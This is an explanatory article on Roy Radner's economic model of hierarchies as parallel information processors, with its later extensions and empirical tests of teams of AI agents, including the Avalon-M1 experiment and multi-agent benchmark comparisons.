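# Radner's model of hierarchies as information processors, and what it says about teams of AI agents

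## What is Radner's model, and which hierarchy is fastest?

Radner's model of decentralized information processing is an economic theory of administrative hierarchies. It treats a firm's managers as processors of limited speed who work in parallel, and is used to find how to connect a given number of them so that a decision arrives as early as possible. The economist Roy Radner gave the standard statement of the model in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), where he measured an organization by the number of processors it uses and the delay between receiving information and acting on it. He took the model's networks from computer science, where they are used to add numbers on parallel computers. Researchers have since applied the model to teams of AI agents.

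The model addresses a gap in the theory of the firm. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, writes that more than a third of all employees in US firms, perhaps as many as half, process information or support people who do. The perfectly rational owner of economic theory would not need these people, because such an owner sees every implication of the data at once and picks the most profitable plan. One person could therefore run a firm of any size. In a 1992 survey, Radner wrote that research had not yet explained, on economic grounds alone, when to expect business firms to organize as hierarchies. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, quotes that passage and another in which Radner acknowledged that the explanation may often be more sociological and psychological than economic.

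Radner had earlier developed team theory with the economist Jacob Marschak, published as a book in 1972. It covers who should learn what, and how each person should act on it, in a group whose members share a goal but hold different information. Van Zandt (1994) points out in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* that team members can compute any function of the information they have, so the theory leaves out the sequence of steps in a calculation and the delay they cause. The economists Keren and Levhari did include time, in papers of 1979 and 1983, but they considered only balanced hierarchies, in which all managers of one rank have the same number of subordinates, all from the rank just below. Radner dropped that restriction and derived the shape of the hierarchy from the calculation itself. According to *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns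 to Scale*, a later working paper, Radner was the first to use a sequential model of computation for organizations.

### The assumptions

The rules are those of an idealized parallel computer, and Cukrowski (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*, restates most of them:

- A processor (a manager or clerk) has an inbox, which can hold any number of waiting items, and a register, which holds one running result.
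- In one unit of time, a processor takes one item from the inbox and combines it with whatever the register holds. Loading an item into an empty register also takes one unit.
- A processor can send the content of its register to any other processor's inbox instantly and for free. The receiver must then spend a unit reading it, just as with a piece of raw data.
- All processors work at the same speed, and none of them makes mistakes or pursues private aims.
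- All N items of a batch arrive at the same moment, and the processors finish with them before the next batch comes in. Radner calls this the one-shot regime.

*Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty* (Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt, 2001) describes the reading rule as an implicit communication cost. It contrasts Radner's model with a simpler one from computer science, the parallel random access machine, in which all processors share a single memory. There, adding N numbers takes N − 1 operations however many processors take part, so dividing the work adds no operations. In Radner's model, every additional processor produces one more report that somebody has to read. The shared-memory machine has another drawback for economists, Van Zandt notes, because any processor can pick up any partial result, so the calculation does not determine who reports to whom. Radner's processors have separate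 memories and must send each other messages, and the pattern of those messages can be read as an organization chart.

Radner calls a network efficient if, for a given number of items N, no other network gives the answer sooner with the same number of processors P, or equally soon with fewer. Processors are the only scarce resource in the model, because it doesn't count the use of data or communication channels.

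The model also requires the operation that combines items to be associative, meaning that (A ∗ B) ∗ C equals A ∗ (B ∗ C), so the grouping of the items does not affect the result. Addition and taking the maximum have this property, but taking the median does not. If one clerk gets the numbers 1, 2 and 9, another gets 3, 4 and 10, and a third gets 6, 7 and 8, the median of their medians is 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 6.

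Radner showed that several common kinds of business decision pass this test, as Cukrowski's paper on hierarchy recounts. One is the linear decision rule, which multiplies each figure by a fixed weight and adds the products. A firm that forecasts total demand from reports on N separate markets uses a rule of this kind. The items can be vectors or matrices as well as single numbers. Choosing the best of N projects also passes the test. The register holds the best proposal so far, and the manager compares it with one more in each unit of time. Pattern matching works in much the same way, with the closest match so far in the register.

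### Building the reduced tree

Meagher and colleagues give an example with two managers and ten figures. Each manager adds five figures, which takes 5 units of time. One then reads the other's subtotal and adds it, so the total is ready after 6 units, compared with 10 for a manager working alone. If both had instead sent their subtotals to a third manager, that manager would have needed 2 units to read and add them. The total would have taken 7 units, and the firm would have employed one more person. A manager who already holds a partial result is therefore a better choice of superior than a new one with an empty register.

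Radner's fastest hierarchy, the reduced tree, applies this principle at every level. Schulte and Grüner (2003) restate the construction in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*. The processors are numbered from 1 to P, and each receives N/P items. When each processor has reduced its items to a single result, every even-numbered processor sends its result to the odd-numbered one just before it, which becomes its superior. Half the processors are now finished. The others are renumbered, and the process repeats until one is left.

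Radner's illustration, which Cukrowski's paper on data processing reproduces, has 40 items and 8 processors. Each processor first reads five items, which takes 5 units of time. In the sixth unit, processors 1, 3, 5 and 7 read the results of 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the seventh, processor 1 reads the result of 3, and processor 5 reads the result of 7. In the eighth, processor 1 reads the result of 5, which gives the final answer. A single processor would have needed 40 units.

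The delay follows directly from the construction. Reading the raw data takes N/P units. Each round of merging takes one unit and halves the number of processors still at work, so going from P down to one takes log₂(P) rounds:

delay = N/P + log₂(P)

This holds when P is a power of two and divides N. Otherwise the processors first read ⌊N/P⌋ full rounds of raw data, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That leaves P partial results and N mod P unread items. Each further unit of time can halve this total, rounding up, so the delay is ⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

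No arrangement of P processors can be faster than the reduced tree, which we can show by counting pieces, where a piece is an unread item or a partial result. The batch starts as N pieces and must end as one. In the first unit all registers are empty, so the processors can load items but cannot combine any. From then on, each combination turns two pieces into one. P processors can make at most P combinations in a unit, and because each combination uses two pieces, there can be at most half as many combinations as pieces. The reduced tree always makes as many combinations as these limits allow. With 64 items and 8 processors, there are still 64 pieces after the first unit, then eight fewer after each unit until 8 remain at the end of the eighth, and then 4, 2 and 1, so the answer is ready after 11 units.

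### What additional processors achieve

For a batch of 64 items, the formula gives these delays:

| Processors (P) | Raw items per processor | Rounds of merging | Delay | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 1 | 33 | 65 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 67 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 71 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 79 |
| 32 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 95 |
| 64 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 127 |

Each of the N raw items must be read once, and each of the P processors except the top one sends a single report that another processor must read, so the total is N + P − 1 operations. At first the extra work is small compared with the time saved. Eight processors cut the delay from 64 units to 11 while performing only 11% more operations than one processor. The returns then diminish quickly, and going from 16 processors to 32 saves only one unit.

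The last doubling, from 32 processors to 64, saves no time. It cuts the reading of raw data from 2 units to 1 but adds a sixth round of merging, which takes one unit. The network of 64 is therefore inefficient by Radner's criterion, since 32 processors reach the answer just as soon. In general, doubling the number of processors from P to 2P saves N/(2P) units of reading and adds one unit of merging, so it shortens the total time only while P is smaller than N/2. An efficient reduced tree therefore gives every processor at least two raw items.

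Seven units is also the least that any staff could achieve with 64 items. Any number of processors can at best halve the number of pieces in each unit after the first, so the delay is at least 1 + log₂(N). This minimum grows slowly. For 1,048,576 items it is 21 units, although reaching it takes 524,288 processors. But it grows without limit, which Radner calls the "iron law of delay" in the 1996 article. Radner presents the law as an instance of a broader regularity in computer science, that the time a computation takes rises without bound as the problem grows, even with unlimited parallel processing. Radner describes this broader claim as a folk theorem, not a general mathematical result. Once a firm has reached the minimum, only faster processors can reduce the delay further.

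All the rows from 1 to 32 processors are efficient, so the choice among them depends on what a processor costs and what a unit of delay costs. It also depends on the assumption that every processor works at a fixed speed. Cukrowski instead let each office's speed depend on the capital and labour it receives, and looked for the cheapest way to forecast demand from 50 sources, counting both the cost of these resources and the loss from a late forecast. When doubling an office's resources doubled its speed, the best organization was a single office, because splitting it in two would have made each half work at half the speed and added a report to read. When an office needed four times the resources to work twice as fast, the best organization was a reduced tree of eight offices.

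Cukrowski's second paper uses this to answer Radner's question of why hierarchies exist. A hierarchy is worthwhile only if giving one office more resources brings diminishing gains in speed and there is enough data for the time saved to outweigh the extra reading. That seems a reasonable economic explanation of why firms divide work. Radner's fixed-speed processors are an extreme case of diminishing gains, since no amount of money makes one faster.

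### Comparison with ordinary hierarchies

The organization charts that most people would draw are slower. Schulte and Grüner give delay formulas for two balanced alternatives. The flattest has one boss, with everyone else reporting directly to that boss. The steepest is a binary tree, in which every manager above the bottom rank has exactly two subordinates. In both, only the bottom rank reads raw data. The formulas give the following for 56 items, a number that divides evenly in all three designs:

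| Hierarchy | Processors | Reading raw data | Merging reports | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced tree | 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| One boss over 7 subordinates | 8 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Balanced binary tree | 7 | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The tree with one boss uses 63 operations, the same number as the reduced tree, but it is slower because all the subordinates are idle while the boss reads their reports. The boss waits 8 units for the first reports, then reads seven, one after another. Hiring more subordinates does not help, because each one adds a report for the boss to read. Schulte and Grüner show that this design is fastest with about √N + 1 managers for N items. For 56 items, that is between 8 and 9, and either number gives a delay of 15. With 15 managers, the delay rises to 18.

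In the binary tree the queues are short, but three of the seven processors sit idle while the other four read 14 items each. The design has one processor fewer than the others, but that doesn't explain its slowness. The next larger binary tree has 15 processors and still takes 13 units of time, 3 more than a reduced tree with 8.

The reduced tree saves those 3 units during merging. Both trees have eight processors that read seven raw items each, followed by three levels of merging. In the binary tree, each superior starts with an empty register and reads two reports, so every level takes 2 units. In the reduced tree, one of the two subordinates does the superior's job. It already holds one of the two results and reads only the other, so every level takes 1 unit and the seven superiors are no longer needed. Cukrowski carries out the same reduction on a smaller tree, in which 7 processors handle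 8 items with a delay of 6 units. Removing its three superiors one at a time leaves four processors. The delay stays at 6 units after the first removal, then falls to 5 and then to 4.

### Skip-level reporting

The resulting organization chart is unusual because a manager's direct subordinates hold different ranks, which economists call skip-level reporting. In the reduced tree with eight processors, the top manager has three direct subordinates. One has no subordinates, another supervises one processor, and the third heads a section of four, including itself. Their ranks differ because their reports are staggered. The most junior subordinate finishes and reports first, and the head of the largest section reports last, so each new report reaches the top manager just as the previous one is done.

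The efficient tree also divides labour in an unfamiliar way, because all managers process the same amount of raw data, as Van Zandt observes. With 64 items and eight processors, the head of the organization reads eight raw figures, as many as the most junior clerk, and then three reports.

In passages from 1992 and 1993 that Cukrowski quotes, Radner says that reporting that skips levels does occur in corporations, and that AT&T even used the term "skip-level reporting", but he concedes that the practice does not seem to be widespread. This counts against the model as a description of existing firms, but it does not affect the proof, which concerns what is fastest under the stated assumptions. Cukrowski argues that these structures are rare because firms depart from those assumptions in two ways. Most of their calculations are much more complicated than adding numbers, and the people who make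 them, unlike processors in a computer, can disagree about which project is best.

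## What changes when work keeps arriving, data go stale or processors err?

Radner's proof that the reduced tree is fastest assumes a single batch of data that does not go stale and processors that make no mistakes. Economists have since relaxed these assumptions one at a time. In most of their models, a tree is still the best route for a calculation, but that route often no longer matches a fixed organization chart.

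### Batches that keep arriving

Few administrations finish one batch of work before the next comes in. In what Radner calls the repeated regime, batches arrive at regular intervals, and salaried managers work on new ones while earlier ones are still in progress. Throughput, the number of batches the firm can handle in a given time, then matters as well as delay.

Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, compare three ways to process batches of four items:

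| Organization | Delay | Operations per batch | Shortest interval between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reduced tree of two managers | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Balanced hierarchy of three managers | 4 | 6 | 2 |

In the balanced hierarchy, two managers read two items each and a third reads their reports. Throughput depends on the busiest manager. The head of the reduced tree works for 3 units of time on every batch, while nobody in the balanced hierarchy works for more than 2. The balanced hierarchy can therefore accept work more often, even though it takes longer to finish each batch.

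Three managers can finish each batch sooner if they rotate roles. Suppose a batch arrives every 2 units. A and B read two items each from the first batch, and A then reads B's result. Meanwhile the second batch has arrived, and B starts on it with C. B reads C's result while C starts on the third batch with A, and C then reads A's result. Every batch now takes 3 units, one less than in the balanced hierarchy, with the same staff and the same throughput. But the firm has no organization chart in the usual sense, because B reports to A, C reports to B, and A reports to C.

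This small case illustrates Van Zandt's general result that the efficient networks in the repeated regime are not hierarchical, although Radner had proposed a class of balanced hierarchies that do well there. Each batch still passes through an efficient network in much the same way as a single batch passes through an efficient one-shot network. *The scheduling and organization of periodic associative computation* (Van Zandt, 1997) shows that in any network without a superfluous manager or instruction, the operations still form a tree or several separate trees. The tree therefore still describes how the firm processes a batch, but no longer who reports to whom.

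A firm that wants a stable organization chart must use the same network for every batch. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) impose this restriction in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, and they value throughput. In their model, absorbing information from others takes time, which people can reduce by specializing in one type of information. The efficient networks are centralized, and people delegate work to subordinates only when they are overloaded. The number of steps to the top also tends to even out across the network. These networks look much more like an ordinary hierarchy than Radner's tree does, which may partly explain why skip-level reporting is rare.

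### Paying for time instead of staff

Radner measures cost by the number of managers, even though half the managers in a reduced tree have nothing to do once merging begins. Meagher and Van Zandt (1998), in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing*, argue that the firm should count only the time managers are busy. This makes parallel work look much cheaper. For a batch of 64 items, going from 16 managers to 32 doubles the cost if the firm counts managers, but raises it by only 20% if the firm counts busy time.

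Radner's sufficient conditions for an efficient network hold whether we count managers or the time they are busy. Counting busy time shows more sharply which networks are inefficient, because an unnecessary operation by an otherwise idle manager adds to busy time but not to the headcount. Meagher and Van Zandt found that counting busy time also strengthens the case for irregular hierarchies.

The choice of measure also matters when work keeps arriving. Van Zandt (1998), in *The scheduling and organization of periodic associative computation*, points out that if the firm pays managers only when they are busy, the repeated problem is equivalent to the one-shot problem. Salaries complicate the problem because they make it worthwhile to fill every idle moment with work from another batch. Schulte and Grüner judge that the reduced tree remains efficient or nearly so after most such changes to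 the model. They name one exception, a 1997 model by the economist Andrea Prat in which some managers work faster than others and earn more.

### Data that go stale

A late answer is less useful because conditions have changed in the meantime. Radner took that loss as given. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) derives it from a forecasting problem. Every period, a firm's several sales offices each report their demand, and the firm needs a new forecast of total demand. A manager can read one report per period.

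A manager working alone needs four periods to make a forecast from four offices' reports. If the manager always reads an office's newest report, the figures in the forecast are 4, 3, 2 and 1 periods old. If two managers read two reports each and one then reads the other's subtotal, the figures are 3, 2, 3 and 2 periods old. Sharing the work removes the oldest figure but also the newest, because one manager spends the last period reading a colleague's subtotal instead of a new report. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to a choice between today's newspaper and a subordinate's summary of the past five days' news.

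When conditions change quickly, the newspaper always wins. Suppose that demand at each office varies independently of the others, with a correlation of γ between one period and the next, and that the firm wants the smallest squared error. A figure that is L periods old then removes a fraction γ^(2L) of the uncertainty about that office's current demand. In the last period before the forecast is due, a manager can read a raw figure, which removes γ². A subordinate's report can only contain figures that are at least two periods old. Even if it covers infinitely many offices, it removes at most

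γ⁴ + γ⁶ + γ⁸ + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ²)

This is more than γ² only if γ² is greater than 1/2, so γ must be above about 0.71. At or below that value, a single manager should compute each forecast, however large the firm is and even if managers cost nothing. The firm still employs many managers because several forecasts are always in progress, but no manager reads another's work.

Above the threshold, sharing the work among managers improves the forecast once there are enough offices. With ten offices and γ = 0.9, one manager can remove 37% of the uncertainty about total demand, and two can remove 45%. With γ = 0.7, one manager can remove 9.6% and two can remove 9.1%. In a slowly changing world, the number of managers per forecast grows without limit as the firm grows, and they merge their results much as Radner's processors do. The reduced tree therefore remains a good design here only if data stay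 useful for long enough.

The iron law of delay is also weaker in the real-time model. Radner's processors must read all N items, so a larger firm always waits longer. A firm that chooses its own forecasting rule can skip some of them. Van Zandt and Radner show that if demand everywhere follows a common trend, a large firm can imitate a small one and forecast from a few recent reports. Delay seriously limits size when every market moves independently, because the firm can't spend the same time processing fresh news from the other markets.

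### Delegating the decision as well as the calculation

So far, subordinates have only helped calculate someone else's decision, but a firm can also let them decide. In Van Zandt's example, a firm divides a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. The best rule gives each shop its estimated need, plus an equal share of any surplus or minus an equal share of any shortfall. The calculation runs on the shared-memory machine, where reading a report takes no processor time, so any advantage of delegation must come from shorter delays.

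For n shops, a central office needs 4 + log₂(n) periods and 3n + 1 operations. With 64 shops, that is 10 periods and 193 operations. If the firm instead forms 8 divisions of 8 shops, each division office applies the same rule to its own shops, which takes 4 + log₂(8) = 7 periods. The centre takes another 7 periods to apply the rule to the 8 divisions, starting from divisional figures that are already 7 periods old.

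| | One central office | Centre with 8 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data used to divide resources within divisions | 10 | 7 |
| Age of data used to divide resources between divisions | 10 | 14 |
| Operations | 193 | 225 |

Most decisions now rest on fresher data, and a few rest on older data. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) gives a formula for weighing the two. An office with s subordinates contributes a value proportional to (s − 1)b^L, where L is the age of its data and b measures how much of their value data keep from one period to the next. If b is 0.9, the single central office contributes 63 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 22. The eight division offices contribute 56 × 0.9⁷, or 26.8, and the centre above them adds 7 × 0.9¹⁴, or 1.6. Delegation thus raises the total value by 29% but requires 17% more operations.

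The centre performs 25 operations, as many as each division office, but contributes less than half as much as any one of them. If managers' time is expensive enough, the firm should close the centre and let the divisions run as separate firms. This is why Van Zandt finds that organizations can only grow so large when managers earn a wage. In a large enough hierarchy, the information that reaches the top is too old to justify paying for the top office.

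Van Zandt also finds that the best hierarchies become smaller and delegate more when the environment changes faster, and that faster managers have the opposite effect. The second prediction seems to conflict with a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, cited in the 1999 version of *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, that linked information technology to smaller firms. Van Zandt and Radner suggest that the same technology makes a firm's competitors move faster, which would favour smaller firms. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to test.

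In *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026) ask whether agents spread across a network do better to act on a current local observation or on an older view of the whole. In their simplest case, two independent sensors each measure a changing quantity, and the goal is to estimate the current average of the two quantities. One current reading removes half the uncertainty. Two readings taken τ seconds ago remove a fraction e^(−2τ/T), where T, the coherence time, measures how slowly the quantities change. The single current reading is therefore better once the pair is more than about 0.35T old.

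The general threshold depends on the decision. Let η be the share of the avoidable loss that remains when each agent knows only its own current state. Local information is better when the global view's delay exceeds (T/2) × ln(1/(1 − η)). If the right action for one agent depends heavily on the others, η is large and a global view is worth a longer wait. On a ring of 64 nodes, Moeller and Krishnamachari varied only how far away a state could be and still matter to the decision. As this reach grew from 0.7 to 6 hops, the best radius of observation grew from one hop to five.

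Their comparison favours local information because it requires all the readings an agent uses to have the same age. An agent that looks further therefore gives up its own current reading. An agent that could keep the fresh reading and add older news from elsewhere would never do worse, and Van Zandt's firm with divisions gains from mixing ages in this way. The theory also leaves out the time it takes to read information, so it cannot determine how many managers a firm should employ.

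### Processors that make mistakes

Schulte and Grüner apply Radner's model to the choice of the best of N options by managers who sometimes choose wrongly. The firm assigns the options to managers at random. Every comparison has the same chance of an error, independent of all other errors, and an error means that the manager discards the better option. If a comparison is right with probability q, the best option survives the reduced tree with probability

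(P/N) × (q + q² + … + q^(N/P − 1) + q^(N/P − 1)) × q^(log₂ P)

The first two factors cover the stage when managers read raw options. The best option is equally likely to be anywhere in its manager's inbox. If it comes last, it has to win only one comparison, and if it comes first or second, it has to win N/P − 1. The final factor covers merging, where the best option must win once per round.

With 56 options and a 10% chance of error per comparison, their formulas give these results:

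| Hierarchy | Processors | Delay | Chance that the best option survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 56 | 16% |
| Balanced binary tree | 7 | 18 | 40% |
| One boss over 7 subordinates | 8 | 15 | 44% |
| Reduced tree | 8 | 10 | 49% |

All four designs make 55 comparisons, since each comparison eliminates one option. The reduced tree does better because it shortens the chain of comparisons an option must win to be chosen. With a single processor, the best option has to win about 28 comparisons on average, and 55 if it is among the first two. In the eight-processor tree, it has to win about 7 on average and never more than 9. The chance of ending up with the worst option also falls, from about 1 in 500 with one processor to 1 in 63,000 with the tree.

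Schulte and Grüner prove that the reduced tree beats both balanced designs in this way for any error rate below one half, if the numbers divide evenly and the designs have about the same staff. A binary tree needs 15 managers to match the quality of a reduced tree with eight. In their model, a firm never has to trade speed for quality, because adding processors to a reduced tree improves both until each processor reads only two options.

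Accuracy still has an upper limit, because even in the largest useful tree the best option must win log₂(N) comparisons to be chosen. It survives them all with probability q^(log₂ N), which at a 10% error rate is 53% for 64 options and 12% for about a million. A faster hierarchy cannot raise this limit, but second opinions might. Garicano and Prat describe a 1986 model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which two people judge the same project. If each recognizes a good project 90% of the time, a firm that acts on either approval accepts 99% of good projects, while a firm that requires both accepts 81%. The more lenient firm also accepts more bad projects. In the reduced tree, no one reconsiders an option that a manager has discarded.

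The gain in quality depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all managers share a prejudice against the best option, and that they otherwise compare correctly. The best option then survives 90% of the time, however many managers there are and however they are arranged. Copies of the same language model may well share such prejudices. Schulte and Grüner also note that, for simplicity, their managers confuse the best option with the worst as easily as with the second best. Real managers presumably confuse it most often with a close rival, and that mistake does less harm.

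### Work that consists of finding an expert

All of these models concern answers that draw on many items. Much of the work in a firm instead involves finding someone who can solve a particular problem. The economist Luis Garicano modeled such work in 2000, and Garicano and Prat call the resulting structure a knowledge hierarchy. Knowledge is the scarce resource in this model, and covering a wider range of problems takes more learning. Workers therefore learn to solve the most common problems and pass the others up to specialists.

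An invented example shows how this determines the shape of the firm. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80% of them, and a specialist spends a tenth of a day on each problem sent up. Fifty workers then send up 10 problems a day, which is enough to occupy one specialist. If the specialists solve nine-tenths of these, only 2% of all problems go further, and one expert at the top can serve 500 workers and their 10 specialists. Training the workers to solve 90% of problems would double the number each specialist can support, but the firm would have to pay to train all 500 of them.

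This organization is a pyramid with a clear division of labour, but Radner's result does not apply to it. Every item in the reduced tree contributes to the answer at the top, whereas the expert at the top of the knowledge hierarchy never hears of 98% of the problems, and most of them take no longer to solve when the firm grows. Both models can apply to one company. A firm that repairs machines in 50 towns can leave most repairs to local mechanics and send the rest to specialists, but it has to add up figures from all 50 towns to forecast its total need for spare parts.

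## Do teams of AI agents behave as the model predicts?

Radner wrote about managers and clerks, but the terms of his model also apply to AI agents. These are language models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as web search. Each agent is a processor because it can write only so much text per second. The delay is the wall-clock time until the final answer. As in Radner's trees, it depends on the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

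Reports differ more from Radner's model. His processors take no time to send a report and one unit of time to read it, whereas agents read much faster than they write. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) assume that an agent reads 15,000 tokens (word fragments) per second and writes 50. A 1,000-token report then takes 20 seconds to write and less than a tenth of a second to read. But it also takes up some of the reader's context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. The agents in this study have room for about 131,000 tokens, and shortly before an agent reaches that limit, a summary replaces the older part of its history. An agent may also need to reason about the report, which it does by writing.

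Some of agents' work resembles an associative operation. If a team searches 64 documents for the best answer to a question, each agent can keep the best passage from its share, and the team can then compare these in any order. Editing a shared program is different, because two changes that each work alone may fail together. Zarov and colleagues note that AI companies give similar advice. OpenAI's documentation recommends sub-agents for tasks that split into independent workstreams, and warns against them when agents must often write to the same data. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that most coding was not yet a good fit for teams.

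### The Avalon-M1 experiment

Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to play every role in a small firm, and compared the results with Radner's predictions. One copy of the model, the CEO, reads the task, hires up to eight specialists and assigns each a role. The specialists are copies of the same model, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. All agents share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work.

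Training took 200 steps and used 147 environments, with tasks such as rebuilding software libraries and betting on sports. Every agent in a team received the same reward, based on what the team had achieved before a time limit, which rose from 2 hours to just over 5 during training. Because time was limited, a team could get a higher reward by working in parallel and finishing more before the deadline.

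The researchers required a CEO and penalized teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the presence of a CEO and the size of the teams are not findings. The model could still learn how to divide the work and whom to contact.

### Speed and team size

The results on speed support Radner's central claim. Zarov and colleagues compared teams of eight specialists with a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. Across 12 benchmarks, the scores were similar, but the team took about a third of the time. On proofs from a mathematics olympiad benchmark, for example, the team took 48 minutes per problem and the single agent took 132. These times exclude waiting for busy servers and measure the longest chain of dependent work, so they correspond closely to Radner's delay.

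A threefold gain is far less than the almost ninefold gain that Radner's formula gives for nine processors on a large batch. The formula assumes that processors can divide all the raw work evenly. If a quarter of the work has to happen in sequence and nine agents share the rest equally, the team is three times as fast as one agent. That is in line with the experiment, in which 26% to 50% of a team's tokens were on the longest chain.

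Teams also need time to plan and hire, whereas the processors in Radner's model have assigned places from the start. On medical questions that took less than three minutes, the team was three times slower than an agent working without extra tokens. In a separate test of research tasks with fixed time limits, teams did worse than a single agent only at the shortest limit, three minutes.

The benefit of adding specialists varied by task:

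| Task (benchmark) | Single agent | 2 specialists | 4 specialists | 8 specialists | Single agent, as many tokens as the team of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% |
| Finding facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% |
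| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% |
| Long engineering problems (EdgeBench) | 18.5% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 18.1% | not tested |

Searching and professional work gained most consistently, as expected of tasks that divide well. Much of the large gain on proofs came from extra thinking, since a single agent with the same number of tokens scored almost as well as the team of eight. On EdgeBench, whose problems run for up to 12 hours, teams of two and four specialists did slightly better than the single agent, but eight specialists brought no gain. Radner's model predicts that additional processors eventually save no time. But its processors never interfere with each other, so it does not predict that adding more makes the answer worse, as seems to happen on some of these tasks.

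These benefits also depend on training. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of team, each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it had alone. They suggest that these models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar software.

### Who coordinates with whom

Early in training, every specialist typically reported directly to the CEO, but later CEOs began to create a middle layer. In 15 environments where teams built software, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. When a team had a lead, the CEO read the lead's record 25 times as often as another specialist's. The CEO also looked at the other specialists 89% less than CEOs looked at comparable specialists in teams without a lead. This matches Radner's idea that a middle manager reduces how much a superior has to read. The lead also became the hub of the team's communication, as Bolton and Dewatripont's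 model predicts.

Zarov and colleagues also measured how much of a team's working time went into coordination, which includes messages, hiring and use of a shared archive. The share rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. They compared this with two formulas, in which P is the number of agents, including the CEO, and each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of the time of both:

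full mesh: share = c(P − 1)

tree: share = 2c(P − 1)/P

In a full mesh, every agent is linked to every other agent, so each has P − 1 links. A tree has P − 1 links in total, and each link has two ends, so the average agent has 2(P − 1)/P links, which is always less than two. The tree formula fits well with c = 0.162, giving 16% for two agents and 29% for nine. The full-mesh formula fits worse than a constant would, even with its best value of c, 0.048, which gives 5% for two agents and 38% for nine.

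This is limited support for Radner. Every tree with P agents has P − 1 links, so the formula is the same for the reduced tree and a flat team under one boss. The tree formula's advantage also depends partly on counting use of the archive as coordination. Most of the additional coordination in larger teams was between specialists. By the end of training, specialists spent about 6% of their time coordinating with each other in teams of two and about 12% in teams of five to eight, while time spent with the CEO never exceeded about 3%. Some of the contact between specialists presumably involved a lead, but specialists would have less contact with each other in a strict reporting hierarchy.

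### Leads who build

The leads' own work fits Radner's model less well. They used tools to produce work, such as code, twice as often as other specialists did. Only 6.5% of their tool calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Zarov and colleagues conclude that a lead mainly builds rather than summarizes. They compare these teams to the "surgical team" in Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which one programmer does the central work and the rest assist.

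Everyone in Radner's reduced tree handles raw data, so a manager who does production work doesn't by itself contradict the model. But the head of the tree also reads more reports than anyone else. When eight processors handle 64 items, reports make up 27% of the head's operations. Avalon's leads, by contrast, coordinate less than the agents around them.

Shared files probably explain much of the difference. A specialist on an Avalon team can fix a bug directly in the shared program, so the lead has nothing to merge. In this respect the teams are more like the shared-memory computer than Radner's processors.

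Training also made teams less likely to divide a program into parts. The share of opening plans that gave each agent a component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Review can be worth the time when agents make mistakes, but Radner's processors make none, so in his model a reviewer would only add delay.

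### Other tests of agent teams

The Avalon results come from one fairly small model. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same total number of tokens. This comparison leaves out speed, the main benefit of teams in Radner's model, but includes the overhead of communication, because tokens used for messages are not available for the task.

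On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63%, compared with 35% for single agents. One agent could study news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, single agents scored 57% and the four kinds of team scored between 17% and 35%. Some teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost immediately. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did about as well as single agents.

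Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark. The term for this threshold in their statistical model was no longer significant once they accounted for having only six benchmarks, although the threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on two of them. If the threshold holds, stronger models have less accuracy to gain from teamwork on any given task, but teamwork may still help them finish sooner.

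Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, whose results Zarov and colleagues summarize, reports tests of much larger teams. Anthropic gave teams of one to 100 agents tasks lasting 24 hours, and scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns. When a team of 100 with only messaging tools translated mathematics into the language of the proof checker Lean, it formed two tiers, with about a dozen agents acting as sub-leads. When the task was to build a knowledge base, agents running the same model kept a flat structure.

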